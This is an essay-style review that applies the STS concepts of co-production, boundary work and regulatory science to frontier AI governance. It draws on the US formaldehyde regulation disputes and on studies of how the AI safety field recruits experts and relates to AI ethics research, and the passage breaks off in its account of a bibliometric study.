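# Co-production, regulatory science and boundary work in the governance of frontier AI

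## Co-production and boundary work: what the concepts claim

In frontier AI governance, the people who define a risk often also build the test for it and advise the state on what the result means. For example, a company may describe a danger, test its own model against that description, and then help a government write the rule. Researchers can ask whether anyone involved has a conflict of interest, and also how the danger, the test and the testers' authority came into being together.

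A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used as evidence about risk. An evaluator is a body outside the developer that runs such tests. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy specifying which safeguards apply when a model has certain dangerous capabilities.

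Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how knowledge and authority come into being together. The field developed from the 1960s onwards between history, sociology, politics and law. In *The Floating Ampersand*, Sheila Jasanoff (2016) describes two lines of work that share the abbreviation STS. American programmes began with the politics of technology, with case studies on nuclear waste, car air bags and vinyl chloride in the workplace. Scholars in Edinburgh and elsewhere in Europe studied how scientists settle what is true. The concept of co-production is meant to unite these two lines of work.

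### Knowledge and social order

Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, gives the concept its fullest statement. The book collects studies of subjects as far apart as African elephants and French research on muscular dystrophy, and its two opening chapters set out what the studies share. Co-production, Jasanoff writes there, is shorthand for a proposition: the ways in which people know and represent the world, nature and society alike, are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge needs social supports, such as laboratories, professions, conventions of proof and people whose word others accept. Social order needs knowledge in turn, since a welfare office cannot work without categories of sickness and need. (In public administration the same word means that citizens help to deliver services, which is a different idea.)

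Stated this generally, the proposition risks being a truism, as Jasanoff herself worries. If it meant only that people make both science and society, it would explain nothing. It is useful as a guide to what to investigate. When a new fact or device appears, researchers look for the changes in roles, rules and institutions that accompanied it. They also look for the knowledge that made an institution's power seem reasonable as it gained that power.

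The proposition rules out two simpler kinds of explanation. Jasanoff rejects technological determinism, the view that an invention such as the computer chip reshapes society around its own inbuilt logic. She points out that the laws, habits and resources with which people take up an invention often exist before it does, and that designers build their own preferences into it. She also rejects social determinism, which treats scientific facts as the products of social forces. Here she is criticising her own field, whose slogan for a time was that scientific knowledge is "socially constructed". The slogan gives society a causal priority that careful research has not found. It also encourages analysts to stop once they have traced a fact back to an interest, a market or a state, without examining the history of that interest, market or state. Her example is David Noble's account of automated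 machine tools, which explains the technology by managers' wish to keep control of the shop floor but leaves capital and class unexplained.

This second point matters most for AI. Developers may well favour tests that their models will pass because they want light rules. But that explanation leaves out how a company came to count as an authority on the danger, and how a vague danger took on a form that anyone could test. A co-productionist has to show case by case whether those omissions matter.

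Jasanoff calls co-production an "idiom" rather than a fully fledged theory with lawlike consistency and predictive power. She means a way of interpreting complicated events that keeps in view what other approaches leave out, and she says such a framework "begs for illustration rather than proof". It follows that no single case can refute it and no number of cases can confirm it. Its worth depends on whether a co-productionist account of an episode explains something that a plainer account misses. Jasanoff makes only a modest claim about prediction, which is that an analyst who understands why an arrangement has lasted may be able to imagine how it could change. This is in some tension with her claim that co-production follows well-documented pathways and does not happen at random, since one could fairly expect such a regular process to allow forecasts.

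### Two strands and four pathways

Jasanoff sorts the research into two strands. Research in the constitutive strand examines how new objects become stable, that is, how people come to treat something as a fixed part of reality that stands apart from politics. It starts from the work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that Western societies make and continually remake the division between nature and society. One example is Dolly, the sheep that researchers near Edinburgh cloned in the 1990s. Presidents and prime ministers reacted to the news before any other laboratory had repeated the work. An exact genetic copy of a living animal had no obvious place in law or custom, and people found one for Dolly by treating her as a product of ordinary animal husbandry. A cloned human being would have been harder to place. Jasanoff values Latour's refusal to assume in advance where nature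 ends and society begins, but she finds his treatment of politics limited. He does not explain who gains and who loses when a new object becomes accepted, or why the same object gains acceptance quickly in one country and remains in dispute in another.

The interactional strand deals with conflicts within an existing order, where people already have a working sense of what counts as science and what counts as politics. Jasanoff's model is Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's study of a quarrel between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes in Restoration England. Boyle claimed to establish facts about nature with an air pump, and Hobbes objected that the authority of the experiment rested on the authority of the experimenter. Boyle responded with a set of practices, including an impersonal style of reporting, that allowed readers to trust what they had not seen. In an unsettled country, deciding whose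 testimony deserved belief also meant deciding what sort of person could safely hold power. Shapin and Schaffer concluded that a solution to the problem of knowledge is also a solution to the problem of social order. Jasanoff accepts this conclusion, but remarks that they question Boyle's science more closely than the politics around it.

A case from colonial Mauritius, which she takes from the historian William Storey, is easier to compare with a plainer explanation. In the 1920s and 1930s small planters grew Uba, a heavy-cropping variety of sugar cane. Uba held less sucrose than the canes of the large estates, but the factories paid by weight, which suited the planters. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for Uba, and the planters rioted. The British government gave them new hybrid canes, which yielded so well that the dispute lapsed. Interests explain most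 of this, since the planters wanted income and the factories wanted sugar. The co-productionist account adds that the old bargain had depended on a particular plant, so the government could alter it by supplying a different cane.

In both strands, Jasanoff finds that co-production most often follows four pathways. One is the making of identities. In vitro fertilisation allows one woman to supply an egg and another to carry the child, so families and courts have to decide afresh what makes someone a mother. Another is the making of institutions, and Mauritius is again the example. After the riots, the colonial government created a Central Board to arbitrate between factories and planters. The Board stopped unlawful deductions from the planters' payments, but its chemists also showed that the planters' canes were poorer in sucrose, which strengthened the argument for paying them less.

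The third pathway, making discourses, means finding words for a new state of affairs or adapting old ones. In Charis Thompson's study of elephant conservation, talk of a single "endangered species" under threat everywhere gave way to talk of African elephants under varying degrees of threat and under loose local management. The two vocabularies imply different policies, with different people in charge. The fourth pathway is making representations, such as maps, models and measurements. Here Jasanoff draws on the political scientist James Scott, who described how modernising planners first produced simplified pictures of forests, villages and cities and then rebuilt the real ones to match. The planners' power had limits, as in Brasília, where a second, unplanned city grew up beside the planned one to house the construction workers and their families, whom the plan had not provided for.

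In *To be inclusive, you need more voices*, a 2014 interview for the international sustainability research programme Future Earth, Jasanoff distinguishes her own concept, strong co-production, from a popular use of the term, which she calls weak co-production. In the weak kind, people with different perspectives meet to produce knowledge that is more robust, and that they accept more readily because they helped to make it. She compares this to the list of contributors at the end of a film. Weak co-production is a method that an organisation can choose to adopt, whereas strong co-production is "something that is going on in the world, like it or not". When people describe the world as it is, they also build in a picture of the world as they want it to be.

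Jasanoff's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments assess climate science. On her account, as well as reporting on a global problem, the IPCC helped to turn climate from a collection of national weather records into one object that belongs to everybody. In that picture, a molecule of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it comes from. In 1991 two Indian writers, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, objected that a subsistence farmer's rice paddy and a rich household's third car should not count alike, and proposed to distinguish "subsistence emissions" from "luxury emissions". Their terms openly mixed physics with ethics. Jasanoff argues that the seemingly neutral unit also carried a judgment, that the history behind an emission does not matter. Her argument is compatible with the fact that a gas's warming effect does not depend on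 where it came from, because the judgment enters when negotiators use the physical unit to divide up responsibility.

The distinction matters for AI policy, where governments often invite companies, academics and campaigners to draft standards jointly. Such drafting is weak co-production by design. Whether it is also strong co-production depends on what the participants settled without noticing, which a list of attendees does not show.

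### Boundary work

Agarwal and Narain crossed a line between scientific and political language that others wanted to keep. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the standard account of how such lines are drawn in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long sought the essential feature that sets science apart. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could in principle refute. Gieryn observed that schools, funding agencies and journal editors separate science from non-science every day without an agreed philosophical criterion, and he set out to study how they do it. He used the term "boundary work" for scientists' public efforts to attribute selected characteristics to science in order to place some other activity outside it. He distinguished three kinds of boundary work by their purpose.

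Boundary work can extend a group's authority into areas that others control. The physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and a place in schools for Victorian science, and his rivals were the Church and engineers. He presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical, indifferent to profit and valuable as culture when arguing against engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from physicists. Gieryn takes this mismatch as his main evidence that Tyndall's description of science depended on which rival he faced.

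Boundary work can also help a group monopolise authority by expelling competitors who claim the same title. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Their leader, George Combe, invited the public to check his claims by their own observation, while his anatomist opponents insisted that only trained specialists could judge. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also refused him a phrenological section, even as physiological psychology absorbed some of phrenology's ideas.

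The third purpose is to protect autonomy. In 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego, for fear of what Soviet scientists might learn. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued that university research was basic science, a very small source of the technology reaching the Soviet military, and should stay free of controls. The panel also argued that American technological leadership rested on that research, and hinted that it deserved more money. Gieryn notes that both claims can be true, since basic knowledge becomes applied knowledge in time. He is interested in how the panel stressed the distinction between basic and applied research when it wanted freedom from controls but blurred it when it wanted funds.

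Science really is both pure and applied, and both empirical and theoretical, so its spokesmen can choose among several true descriptions. Their interests guide the choice, but Gieryn does not consider this dishonest. Boundary work does not always succeed. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, lost the argument to the engineers and resigned. British public spending on civil science reached £2 million by 1914, two decades after Tyndall's death, but Gieryn claims only that the ideology seems to have helped, and his evidence does not separate its effect from that of other changes in those years.

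### Organisations that answer to both sides

The line between technical and political questions is especially hard to maintain in regulatory science, which is knowledge that people produce to support a regulatory decision, under deadlines, legal challenge and scrutiny by interested parties. Jasanoff's earlier research on scientific advisers to American agencies suggested that a blurred line can produce better policy than a strict separation. However, *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) points out that nobody had said how much blurring helps and how much does damage.

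David Guston proposed the boundary organization, a body that sits between science and politics and meets three conditions. First, it gives both sides an opportunity to create things that each can use for its own purposes. A patent, for example, establishes a scientist's priority and gives a politician a measure of what research has produced. Second, it involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. Third, it is accountable to each side separately.

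The last condition rests on the economic theory of delegation, which *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) applies to research policy. A principal who cannot do a task hands it to an agent who knows more about it. The principal may choose the wrong agent because he cannot judge the candidates (adverse selection), or may be unable to tell whether the agent is doing the job (moral hazard). Governments that fund science face both problems because scientists know more than politicians about how research is conducted. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals who both depend on it, one in science and one in politics. Its stability comes from having to satisfy both. Guston and colleagues call it a site of co-production because it produces knowledge and a working relationship between scientists and officials in the same process.

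Their first example is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly funded to support and review research on air pollution. The evidence for the wider hypothesis, that such bodies help usable knowledge pass between science and policy, was preliminary. The workshop examined five candidate organisations, and its stated purpose was a "plausibility probe" rather than a formal test. A reputation for serving both sides also does not guarantee survival. The Office of Technology Assessment had won respect in Washington for its political neutrality, but a new Republican Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly as a gesture of fiscal discipline.

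### Questions for a case

Researchers can use these concepts to ask questions about a particular case. Which category of risk, test or standard developed together with which office, profession or legal duty? Who gained authority as a result, and who lost the standing to speak? Where did someone draw the line between the technical and the political, and did it move when the audience or the stakes changed? What observation would show that the concept adds nothing?

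The limits of these concepts need to be set in advance, because otherwise the concepts will seem to fit every case. Co-production adds nothing to the account of an episode if the technical category was complete before the institution existed and stayed the same when the institution changed. It also adds nothing if who wanted what, and who had the power to get it, explains the outcome equally well. Boundary work adds nothing if speakers keep the line between science and politics in one place even when they lose money or influence by doing so. A body that in practice answers to only one side is not a boundary organization, whatever its charter says. If a developer could shut out an evaluator at will and no government would object, the evaluator would be a contractor, and the ordinary language of contracts would describe its position better.

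## Chemical carcinogens before American regulators: how regulatory science works

Jasanoff developed the idea of regulatory science from a series of American disputes over whether particular chemicals cause cancer, in which a federal agency had to decide before scientists agreed. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 to reduce pollution that people could already observe. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff 1992) describes how Congress changed this task almost at once. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, required the agency to regulate chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk" to health. A risk is a harm that may never happen, so officials now had to make predictions. In the same year, a federal appeals court made this easier by ruling that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

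Because officials could act on incomplete evidence, their opponents also had more to attack. Officials inferred the effects of low doses from experiments with high ones, often by untried methods. They did this in open proceedings, where companies and campaigners could contest every step. Formaldehyde, one of the cases in Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), went through all the stages of such a contest. The book describes scientific advisers as a fifth branch of government.

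### The rat study and three agencies

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in plywood glue and permanent-press fabrics, and in the 1970s builders put it into the walls of many American homes as foam insulation. Because it irritates the eyes and lungs, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' exposure to 3 parts per million (ppm) in 1972. Cancer became an issue in 1979, when the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology (CIIT), a laboratory funded mainly by chemical companies, released the first results of a two-year experiment on rats and mice.

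*Formaldehyde Science* (Putnam and Graham, 1993) reports that 103 of 206 rats exposed to formaldehyde at 14.3 ppm, the highest concentration, developed nasal cancer. At 5.6 ppm 2 of 210 did, and at 2 ppm none did. Only two mice developed such tumours, both at the highest concentration. Raising the concentration two and a half times multiplied the rats' tumours about fiftyfold, which left open whether low concentrations were harmless. Nobody knew, either, how closely people resembled rats, which breathe only through the nose.

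Under federal guidelines from the late 1970s, regulators were to treat a valid positive animal test as presumptive evidence of a risk to people where good human evidence was lacking. CIIT reported its findings to the EPA in November 1980. A panel of scientists under the National Toxicology Program then concluded, as Mayo (1988) recounts, that formaldehyde "should be presumed to pose a risk of cancer to humans". A presumption is a legal device by which people accept a claim until someone shows otherwise, and here it partly took the place of a scientific finding.

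Three agencies responded differently to the CIIT rat study. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the foam from homes and schools in 1982, estimating that it would cause up to 1.8 extra cancers per 10,000 insulated homes. A federal appeals court overturned the ban a year later because the commission had relied on the CIIT study alone to establish the risk to people. OSHA's leaders said that the tumours had appeared at higher concentrations than workers encountered, and took no formal action until the United Auto Workers and others sued and a court intervened. The EPA, under Anne Gorsuch, declined to give formaldehyde priority. It reversed that decision in 1984, after William Ruckelshaus had replaced her and while the same union was suing alongside the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

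Politics and litigation explain most of this. The EPA reversed its position even though the rat study had not changed, and co-production adds little to the explanation of that reversal. The next dispute is harder to explain by who held office.

### What dose did the rats receive?

CIIT's scientists came to argue for measuring the dose of formaldehyde that reached the tissue instead of the concentration in the air. Using radioactively labelled formaldehyde, they measured how much bound to DNA in the lining of rats' noses. Binding was 10.5 times as high at 6 ppm as at 2 ppm, although the concentration was only three times as high. If cancer depends on the dose that reaches the tissue, low concentrations are less dangerous than regulators had assumed.

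Two of the scientists, Starr and Buck, worked out what this meant for risk. They used a standard model of the period, in which the added lifetime risk of a tumour at dose *d* is

1 − exp[−(*q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + *q*₃*d*³)]

and the analyst fits the *q* values to the tumour counts. At low doses even a small *q*₁, the straight-line term, dominates the result, yet an experiment with so few tumours at low doses cannot fix its value. On the best-fitting curve, cutting the concentration from 1 ppm to 0.1 ppm cuts the risk a thousandfold, as the cubed term alone would. A cautious analyst uses the upper 95 per cent confidence limit instead, which is roughly the highest risk that the data do not rule out, and this falls only about elevenfold. At 0.1 ppm the cautious figure is some 640 times the best estimate. Switching from air concentration to tissue dose lowers the best estimate about 53 times but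 the cautious figure only 2.6 times. The choice of statistic thus mattered more than the new measurements, and that choice depends partly on how much caution people think regulators owe the public.

The EPA's Office of Toxic Substances left the tissue-dose model out of its draft assessment in 1985 and asked the agency's outside reviewers, the Science Advisory Board, for advice. The board's committee liked the draft, but several members wanted the model included, and the committee recommended a separate panel. The EPA and a consulting firm convened seven scientists, who reported in January 1986. They called the research an important first step but found its methods too weak to support a numerical estimate. CIIT objected without success. The EPA again left the model out of its final assessment in 1987, calling its use "premature".

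The dispute over formaldehyde continued after researchers studied exposed workers. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute and two chemical companies, DuPont and Monsanto, followed more than 26,500 workers at ten plants. Among exposed white men, 201 died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 182. The scientists saw little evidence that formaldehyde was responsible, because cancers did not rise consistently with exposure. Labour unions and some of the study's own external reviewers rejected that interpretation, and critics accused the scientists of working too closely with industry. The same scientists later suggested that formaldehyde and dust together might cause a rare throat cancer. This time, the owners of the plant where most of those tumours had occurred objected.

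By 1991 CIIT had improved its methods and repeated the work on rhesus monkeys. The EPA's staff now accepted the data, which lowered their cautious estimate about sixfold using the rats and fiftyfold using the monkeys. Murray Cohn, the consumer commission's chief scientist on formaldehyde and a published critic of the early experiments, also thought the new ones much better. OSHA nevertheless kept the old assessment when it lowered the workplace limit to 0.75 ppm in 1992. Using the new data would have meant reopening the official record at great expense. Supporters of the data did not claim that they would justify a different limit, and industry wanted certainty more than further proceedings. Putnam and Graham describe two agencies that had the same experiments but used different estimates, largely because they were at different stages of their own procedures.

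### How regulatory science differs from research science

Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, sets the two kinds of science side by side. The table condenses her comparison.

| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Truths relevant to policy | Original and significant truths |
| Setting | Government and industry | Universities |
| Product | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
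| Timing | Statutory deadlines and political pressure | Open-ended |
| Choices | Accept or reject the evidence | Accept, reject or wait for more |
| Reviewers and critics | Congress, courts, the media, regulatory peer reviewers | Professional peers |
| Standard of proof | Approved protocols, agency guidelines and legal tests such as "substantial evidence" | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance |

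She calls these ideal types, and real cases mix features from different columns. Regulators sometimes wait, as the EPA did over the tissue-dose data, but the existing exposure continues while they do. A researcher who thinks a method is premature can keep improving it without affecting anyone else, whereas when the EPA called a method premature, it was also choosing the higher of two official estimates of danger.

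Todt and Luján (2025), in *Methodological tensions in risk assessment and benefit assessment*, argue that better data can settle a dispute in academic science but not in regulation, where people disagree about what the rules are for. Their clearest example is European law on health claims for food. Officials who want to protect shoppers from false claims demand clinical trials, and so reject some true claims. Critics who want more people to eat healthy food would accept weaker evidence and allow more false claims, and no experiment can determine which error is worse. The formaldehyde case supports this argument only in part, since better experiments did not change the workplace limit but did persuade the EPA's staff and a hostile expert at another agency.

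### Risk assessment and risk management

In rule-making, opponents take a scientific claim apart to expose its assumptions, and the agency must then put together a plausible case for acting. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, argues that scientists, officials and interest groups compete for the right to interpret evidence partly through the labels they use. She examines three groups of terms: "trans-science" or "science policy", "risk assessment" and "risk management", and "peer review". Trans-science, for instance, is the physicist Alvin Weinberg's name for questions that can be put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. An official who can classify a question as trans-science has a reason to settle it without the scientists.

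The distinction between risk assessment and risk management became official doctrine in the 1980s. Risk assessors estimate how likely a chemical is to cause harm, and risk managers decide what to do about it, weighing cost, law and public opinion. The National Research Council issued a report on the distinction in 1983, prompted by fears that policy had distorted the reading of animal studies. Ruckelshaus, returning to an agency that many suspected of serving industry, made separating the two one of his main aims.

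This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it gave one group authority over the numbers and kept another group away from them. The separation also made it harder for an administrator to order a convenient estimate, but it could not remove policy from the numbers. OSHA calculated that its 1992 limit would prevent 0.2 cancers over 45 years on its best estimate and 72 on its cautious one. A manager given only the figure of 72 would also have been given a decision about how cautious to be.

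### When advisers succeed

If the boundary is partly a matter of agreement, an agency might do better to negotiate it than to insist on it. In the 1993 article, Jasanoff tests this idea on four other disputes. In the late 1970s the EPA told its advisers that the meaning of "adverse health effect" in its ozone standard was a policy question outside their remit, and looked for a friendlier committee. This drew a lawsuit and much criticism. In the next review the EPA let the official committee discuss the definition, met with the committee at least twice, and won its support.

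The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar success with sulfites, food preservatives that can cause fatal allergic reactions. Its expert panel first proposed warning labels, but recommended a partial ban after hearing from consumers, industry and scientists at a public meeting. With the sweetener aspartame, by contrast, the FDA had three scientists hear evidence almost as judges. They asked for more tests on brain tumours, but the agency approved the product for some uses without those tests.

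The worst result came with Alar, a plant growth regulator. EPA staff judged it a significant cancer risk, but a scientific panel rejected all the animal studies, and the agency asked the manufacturer for new ones. The new studies appeared to confirm the danger. By then environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry, and an alarming assessment by the Natural Resources Defense Council had reached the public. The manufacturer withdrew Alar under consumer pressure.

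Jasanoff concludes that advisers succeed when they can discuss questions on the border of science and policy with the agency and interested parties, early and more than once. She still wants them institutionally separate from the officials who decide, because an agency needs people with scientific standing to certify its evidence. Four cases are weak support for such a rule, and she concedes that the EPA's technical case on ozone had also improved between the two reviews. She judges the sulfite panel a success because the ban met no serious opposition, but that shows only that people accepted the decision, not that it protected the right people.

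Successful advisers produce what Jasanoff calls a "serviceable truth". *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) traces the term to *The Fifth Branch* and asks how much deference a scientific claim deserves for a particular legal purpose, rather than simply how good the science is. Her article *Back from the Brink*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, defines such truths as robust statements about the world with enough support from both science and society to serve as a basis for collective decisions. OSHA's old risk assessment met that definition in 1992, when companies and unions could accept a limit based on it even though newer data existed.

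Such a truth can later lose its support. In 2004 a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. Papers attacking the classification began to appear the same year. The Formaldehyde Council funded them, according to *What's Science Got to Do with It* (2017), a piece from the industrial hygienists' association AIHA. The piece defends the agency's process and was written by someone who has sat on three of the agency's working groups.

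### Industry bias as a rival explanation

The sociologist John Abraham gives a less forgiving account of drug companies' dealings with regulators. He argues that commercial interests consistently bias the science towards approval, and that an analyst can demonstrate this by comparing the conduct of companies and officials with the regulators' own standards. The analyst needs only a rule that was in force at the time and evidence that people departed from it in the manufacturer's favour, not a neutral view of nature from outside society. Demortain (2017), in *Expertise, Regulatory Science and the Evaluation of Technology and Risk*, cites Abraham's research for the charge that closed negotiations over evidence serve the regulated industry and the expansion of markets.

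Independent evidence supports the claim about direction. Todt and Luján report the philosopher Miriam Solomon's finding that industry helps to pay for about half of pharmaceutical trials, and that these trials are more likely to favour the drug. The bias appears even in high-quality trials. This strengthens Abraham's conclusion but weakens his method, because comparing a trial with official standards will not detect bias if the trial meets them.

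In her 1993 article, Jasanoff distinguishes her position from theories of political capture, which attribute scientific disputes to deliberate manipulation. She could reply that toxicologists and epidemiologists can differ honestly about what makes an experiment well controlled, and that their employers and training may influence them without any breach of a rule. The rule itself also has a history, which companies may have influenced. This reply rests on symmetry, the principle that researchers should explain accepted and rejected claims in the same way. Abraham's approach, by contrast, requires researchers to say at some point that one side got the science wrong.

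The formaldehyde case fits neither account perfectly. CIIT's later research consistently pointed towards a lower risk, as its funders would have wanted, but the same laboratory had produced the damaging rat study. The EPA's panel rejected the industry's data in 1986, which corporate bias would not predict, and there was not yet a settled standard for tissue-dose studies against which bias could be shown. Abraham's explanation is the better one to try first where a clear standard exists and company and regulator meet in private. Jasanoff's is more useful when the standard itself is in dispute.

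### How standards select the evidence

Later research has moved from disputes over single chemicals to the standards that determine which studies count. Demortain describes the FDA's 2012 decision to keep permitting bisphenol A, although academic researchers had reported harm at low doses. The agency excluded most of their studies or gave them little weight, largely because the laboratories did not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping, staff and equipment. Regulators had introduced these rules to keep low-quality private laboratories out of the testing market, and the rules do not define a valid experiment. Certified laboratories tend to run standard high-dose tests, so applying the rules at the start removed much of the evidence about low doses.

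Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne, whom Demortain also discusses, found an even closer fit between scientific method and regulatory power. Toxicologists assume that a chemical has a safe threshold and that this threshold is similar in animals and people. The assumption makes their animal tests authoritative and gives officials a number they can turn directly into a legal limit, so neither group has much reason to question it. This is co-production in the strict sense, because the same assumption supports both the profession and regulatory power.

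Demortain has reservations about the term "regulatory science". Contrasting it with research science can idealise research science, and the parties to a dispute use the word "science" to promote their own evidence over that of patients, doctors or campaigners. Much of the selection of evidence also happens before any advisory committee meets. He therefore prefers to study "regulatory knowledge", which includes all the experience that people bring to a product, and to ask who decides which part of it becomes official.

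### The conditions behind the case

The conditions of the formaldehyde dispute are easy to overlook because every American agency of the period worked under them. Statutes required officials to consider risk and to meet a standard of proof, and others could accuse them of falling short of it. Agencies could ban a product or restrict its use. They could also refuse evidence that a company offered, as the EPA did for several years with CIIT's tissue-dose data. These powers gave companies a reason to pay for better experiments.

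In reviewing the agencies' decisions, courts struck down the ban on foam insulation but also forced OSHA to consider the workers. They could do this only because organised opponents brought cases. A trade union and an environmental group had the money and legal standing to sue, while industry had its own laboratory and trade association. Each side employed people who could find weaknesses in the other's science.

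Finally, agencies had to publish their reasoning and answer objections to it, so outsiders could see which data an assessment had left out and why. This openness also prolonged the dispute. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, observes that Americans prefer open, adversarial contests over facts even though these make agreement harder to reach. Many European countries have relied more on experts who negotiate behind closed doors, which is more likely to produce consensus but leaves outsiders with less to examine.

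## Who counts as an AI safety expert: the field and its border with AI ethics

Governments that wanted advice on advanced AI in 2023 had no established profession to consult. AI safety had no licence or standard degree, and its leading figures were still working out what the danger was. When American agencies needed advice on formaldehyde, by contrast, they consulted toxicologists and epidemiologists, whose professions were older than the dispute. Jasanoff counts the making of identities among the pathways of co-production, and the AI safety expert is a recent example of such an identity.

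*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates AI safety and AI ethics as formal fields from the mid-2010s. Safety researchers at first worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Much of their motivation came from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that a machine more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Ethics researchers studied harms from systems already in use, such as hiring software that repeats past discrimination or face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

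### How a community produced its experts

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They began in spring 2022, while the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, that they started from the fund's grants to see who worked on AI safety.

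According to Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, the team also read the founding texts on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and two related ideas, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). The team traced which research, fellowships and organisations the field's donors funded. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, but Ahmed describes a map drawn mostly from texts and grants. Such a map can show how people enter a field and who pays them, but it shows less about how they weigh evidence when they disagree.

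An epistemic culture, a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. Ahmed and her colleagues identified four mechanisms that maintain the epistemic culture of AI safety. Online forums and career advice bring people in. A student who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can find others debating it on the Effective Altruism Forum or the similar site LessWrong, and the non-profit 80,000 Hours may then steer her towards a job on alignment at OpenAI. Forecasting adds urgency. Organisations hire forecasters to predict when a model will reach a given score on a test, and if a model reaches it sooner than predicted, some in the field take this as a reason to spend more on safety research.

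Research papers define AI safety as covering unexpected abilities in larger models, alignment and robustness against rare disasters, and they group privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias in a catch-all category called systemic safety. Much of the research appears without peer review on web forums, where others quickly build on it. Prize competitions offer up to $1 million, divided among the winners, for answers to technical problems, and many now take place at academic computer science conferences.

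Co-production describes the prizes well, because whoever sets a competition defines the problem, and the winner produces a solution and gains a reputation for expertise in that problem.

Money is a plainer explanation for the community's growth, but it does not explain why newcomers adopted one account of the danger over another. The community kept growing after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its fund closed. This does not rule out money as the main cause, since other wealthy donors remained and the release of ChatGPT that month gave many outsiders their own reasons for concern. Ahmed notes that a growing number of newcomers have no tie to effective altruism but still pass through institutions its members shaped.

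The community may also be less uniform than the phrase "epistemic culture" suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean found more opposition to the standard positions than expected, and a field more divided than an outsider might think. The sample is small, but the disagreement suggests that the institutions pass on a set of questions more reliably than they pass on answers to them.

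### From forums to policy

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community's ideas will keep reaching public debate because its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. In her 2023 essay, Ahmed gives an example. Leading safety figures had long argued that the US government should monitor large quantities of computing power, and President Biden's executive order of that year invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to govern the largest models. The order was vaguer about discrimination and workers' rights.

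Ahmed adds in a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from the safety field. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* special issue, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that non-profits in the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

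These facts are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because officials worried about China or weapons had their own reasons to monitor computing power. To show that safety experts changed the order, someone would have to trace a clause to their advice and find that officials had previously intended something else.

Ahmed criticises the safety community for its insularity and says that some forum users advise each other not to mention links to effective altruism, but her own study appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed each other's work. The editors told Hendrix that they had wanted a "supportive" review process because earlier reviewers had found several of the papers too negative about the computing community. The review process does not make the findings wrong, but a symmetrical account would also examine how AI ethics recruits, funds and certifies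 its own experts, and Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left that community aside.

### Measuring the border

Roytburg and Miller examined both communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then judged whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

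Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of all keywords it matched. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent scored 1 (pure safety), 45.9 per cent scored 0 (pure ethics) and only 9.5 per cent were mixed. They scored authors in the same way from their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

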